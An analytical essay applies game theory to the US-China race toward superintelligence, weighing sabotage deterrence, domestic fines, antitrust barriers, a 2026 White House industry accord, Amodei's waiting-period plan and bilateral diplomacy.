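The older theory behind this worry is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. One state arms to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and arms in turn, and both can end up worse off even if neither wanted to attack. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, applies Jervis's point that the problem is worse when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. That distinction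 is hard to draw with AI because the same system may be useful for both. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

It is unclear whether China is racing at all. According to an article in The Wire China, the country isn't currently racing towards AGI and has a strong appetite for cooperation on risks. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China. A government determined to win by any means would be unlikely to allow those sales.

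If China is choosing to go slowly while America races, its G0 is positive, and the usual American description of the game is wrong. But China may be slower because it lacks chips, in which case its pace is little evidence of its preferences. Or its leaders may not yet believe that superintelligence is near, in which case American talk of a race to dominate the world could change their minds.

### Sabotage and brinkmanship

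*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a different way to prevent a race, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first through covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres.

The threat of attack works mainly by reducing T, the payoff from racing while the rival slows. In a prisoner's dilemma with T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0, suppose that a state that slows always tries to disable a rival that races. A successful attack leaves both states with 2, and the attempt lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 whether or not it succeeds.

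| Chance that sabotage succeeds | T | S | G1 | G0 | K | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 5 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 3.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 75% | 2.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 | Stag hunt |
| 100% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Border with harmony |

In this example, sabotage has to work more than two-thirds of the time to make mutual slowing stable. *Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to doubt that it would work that often. Important projects will probably improve their security, perhaps by using AI to find and fix weaknesses. Attacks on data centres also do little to stop progress in algorithms and chips, which will eventually make very large data centres unnecessary. Deterrence might therefore delay a race for some years without ending it.

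If hacking and covert sabotage stop working, only missiles are left. A state then has to decide whether to strike a nuclear-armed rival, and the rival has to decide whether to call its bluff. This is a game of chicken. Suppose each side gets 5 for standing firm alone, 3 if both yield, 0 for yielding alone and −10 for war. If yielding counts as slowing, K is −12. Each side stands firm if it thinks the other is more than 83% likely to yield, so both have a reason to seem reckless. The threat of sabotage can therefore turn the choice of how fast to develop AI into a stag hunt, but only by adding a second game in which reassuring a rival is dangerous because it encourages the rival to stand firm.

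*A Theory of International AI Coordination* predicts that games of chicken will be rare in technology races, because states have continual opportunities to coordinate. A crisis over a data centre would be an exception, since any attack would have to come before the system was finished. The attacker might also be mistaken. *Against racing to AGI* gives the hypothetical example of a state that wrongly believes its rival is training the most advanced AI system yet in a particular data centre.

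Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or America going to war over something as apparently harmless as training an AI model. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to avoid an unfavourable shift in power. If they are right, a threat of war over AI training would be least believable early on, when carrying it out would be safest.

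A more basic objection, from a Lowy Institute essay, is that states may consider losing sovereignty worse than mutual destruction. In the example above, yielding alone would then be worth less than −10. Standing firm would be the dominant strategy, and the threat of war would no longer deter anyone.

### Penalties and linked games

A government has a simpler tool within its own borders, which is to punish companies that race. The next example applies the prisoner's dilemma with T, R, P, S = 4, 3, 1, −1, where K is +1, to two American companies. If a Chinese rival races, an American company that slows loses another 2, while one that races loses nothing more. The numbers in brackets are G1 and G0.

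| Fine on racing | Chinese rival slows | Chinese rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prisoner's dilemma (−1, −2) | Border with deadlock (−3, −4) |
| 1.5 | Stag hunt (0.5, −0.5) | Prisoner's dilemma (−1.5, −2.5) |
| 2.5 | Harmony (1.5, 0.5) | Prisoner's dilemma (−0.5, −1.5) |
| 3.5 | Harmony (2.5, 1.5) | Stag hunt (0.5, −0.5) |
| 4.5 | Harmony (3.5, 2.5) | Harmony (1.5, 0.5) |

An expected fine of 2.5 is enough to make both companies slow if China is slowing too. If China races, both companies would rather pay the fine than slow. If regulators catch only a quarter of violations, an expected fine of 2.5 requires an actual fine of 10. A company can't pay more than it owns, which is one reason to give regulators the power to stop a training run as well.

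A fine of 4.5 would make the companies slow down whatever China did. But the government would then be slowing its whole country's AI development while its rival raced, and if its own G0 is negative, it will be tempted to repeal the law. Companies that expect a repeal have less reason to move staff and computing power away from the race. The contest between states therefore affects which game the companies play, because it determines which penalties can last.

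An American law could be written to take effect only once China adopted a similar limit. That would protect America from slowing alone, but if China set the same condition, neither law would take effect. Export controls on chips might help by weakening the foreign rival. In the example, if controls cut the loss to a racing Chinese rival from 2 to 1, a fine of just over 3 would be enough for harmony, instead of just over 4. The controls could also make China more suspicious of American offers to slow down together.

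A national law is easier for foreigners to observe than a company's promise, and harder to abandon quietly. If slowing is a strategic complement for China, a credible American law would make China more willing to slow.

### When competition law punishes cooperation

American antitrust law already works against a joint slowdown. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly looks a lot like that. Felstead warned about this danger.

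Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's rule against its engineers bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the law doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is harmful.

The legal risk lowers R, because it arises only if companies slow by agreement. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, an expected legal cost of 1.5 reduces R from 4 to 2.5. G1 falls from 1 to −0.5 and K from 3 to 1.5, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A company may lawfully slow down on its own, but in a stag hunt it needs assurance that its rivals will slow too, and exchanging such assurances creates the legal risk.

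Antitrust scrutiny of an agreement to slow down is justified, since a cartel could use the same agreement to keep out newcomers and raise prices. Legislators could address this by setting the limit themselves or by exempting a supervised agreement. Companies can generally ask for such a law together without breaking antitrust rules, which may partly explain why they have appealed to Washington instead of making a deal among themselves.

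### The White House accord and Amodei's plan

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
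- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and doesn't limit the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding". Audits cost a company about the same whether it slows or races, so, as in Gan's model, they barely change its gain from slowing, whether its rivals slow or race. Audits could still help in a stag hunt by showing companies what their rivals are doing. But in Mascellino's account, the auditors report to each company's own board, which does little to reassure anyone else.

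The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. These meetings give them a place to discuss a slowdown, but an accord without legal force doesn't change antitrust law. Even if the current administration chose not to object, states and private plaintiffs could still sue.

According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The accord mentions possible future laws, so it is consistent with both views.

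Amodei's November legislative plan goes much further. It would let the government block risky training and would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training is in effect a very large fine on racing. If the government used that power consistently, American companies would no longer need to trust each other.

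They would still have to worry about China. Three waits of 75 days would use up more than seven months of an American lead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. But Chinese developers might not be able to keep up that pace, because laggards partly catch up by training on the leader's models, as *Against racing to AGI* notes. A slower leader gives them less to copy, which raises America's payoff from slowing alone and means the waits might use up less than 225 days of the lead.

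Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which is an objection to who would profit from the law. A rule can protect established companies and still make it worthwhile for all of them to slow down. Whether it protects them depends on its details. A waiting period for companies with much stronger models would affect the leaders first, whereas expensive paperwork for everyone would mainly hurt newcomers.

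### Diplomacy between the United States and China

China first responded with hostility to the American calls for a slowdown. Collins (2026), in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, reports that Beijing described them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". In his September essay, Amodei had warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and proposed slowing only as far as America's lead allowed. To Beijing, this was an offer to slow down together and stay in second place, which lowers China's R. Its reaction is therefore weak evidence about how it would respond to an offer on equal terms.

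Shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) said in its headline that each country saw the other as the problem. At the White House, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The concrete result of the Trump-Xi summit was an agreement to keep talking and to discuss a system for the two governments to notify each other of incidents. Accounts of the summit differ in emphasis. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) led with the new line of communication, while Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) quotes the US trade representative as seeing "no specific new AI developments".

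Such a system wouldn't change the payoffs from slowing or racing. It could make a sabotage crisis less likely, because a government whose data centre failed could ask whether it was an accident before retaliating. It might also help the two governments form a common view of the danger, if each believed the other's reports.

Neither leader has changed his position much since. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump had rejected such calls by 2 October. When the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated the call for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

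Xi's position sounds more cooperative, but China gives up little by taking it. A country that is behind benefits when the leading country slows, whether or not it plans to slow as well. An American offer of equal and verifiable limits would be a better test of China's willingness to cooperate, but the United States hasn't made one.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The proposal covers human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so an agreement could give each a better view of the other's most advanced projects. Like the White House accord, the outline neither limits the speed of development nor penalises racing. The compact could help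 if the two countries are in a stag hunt, but it gives a government that prefers racing no reason to stop.
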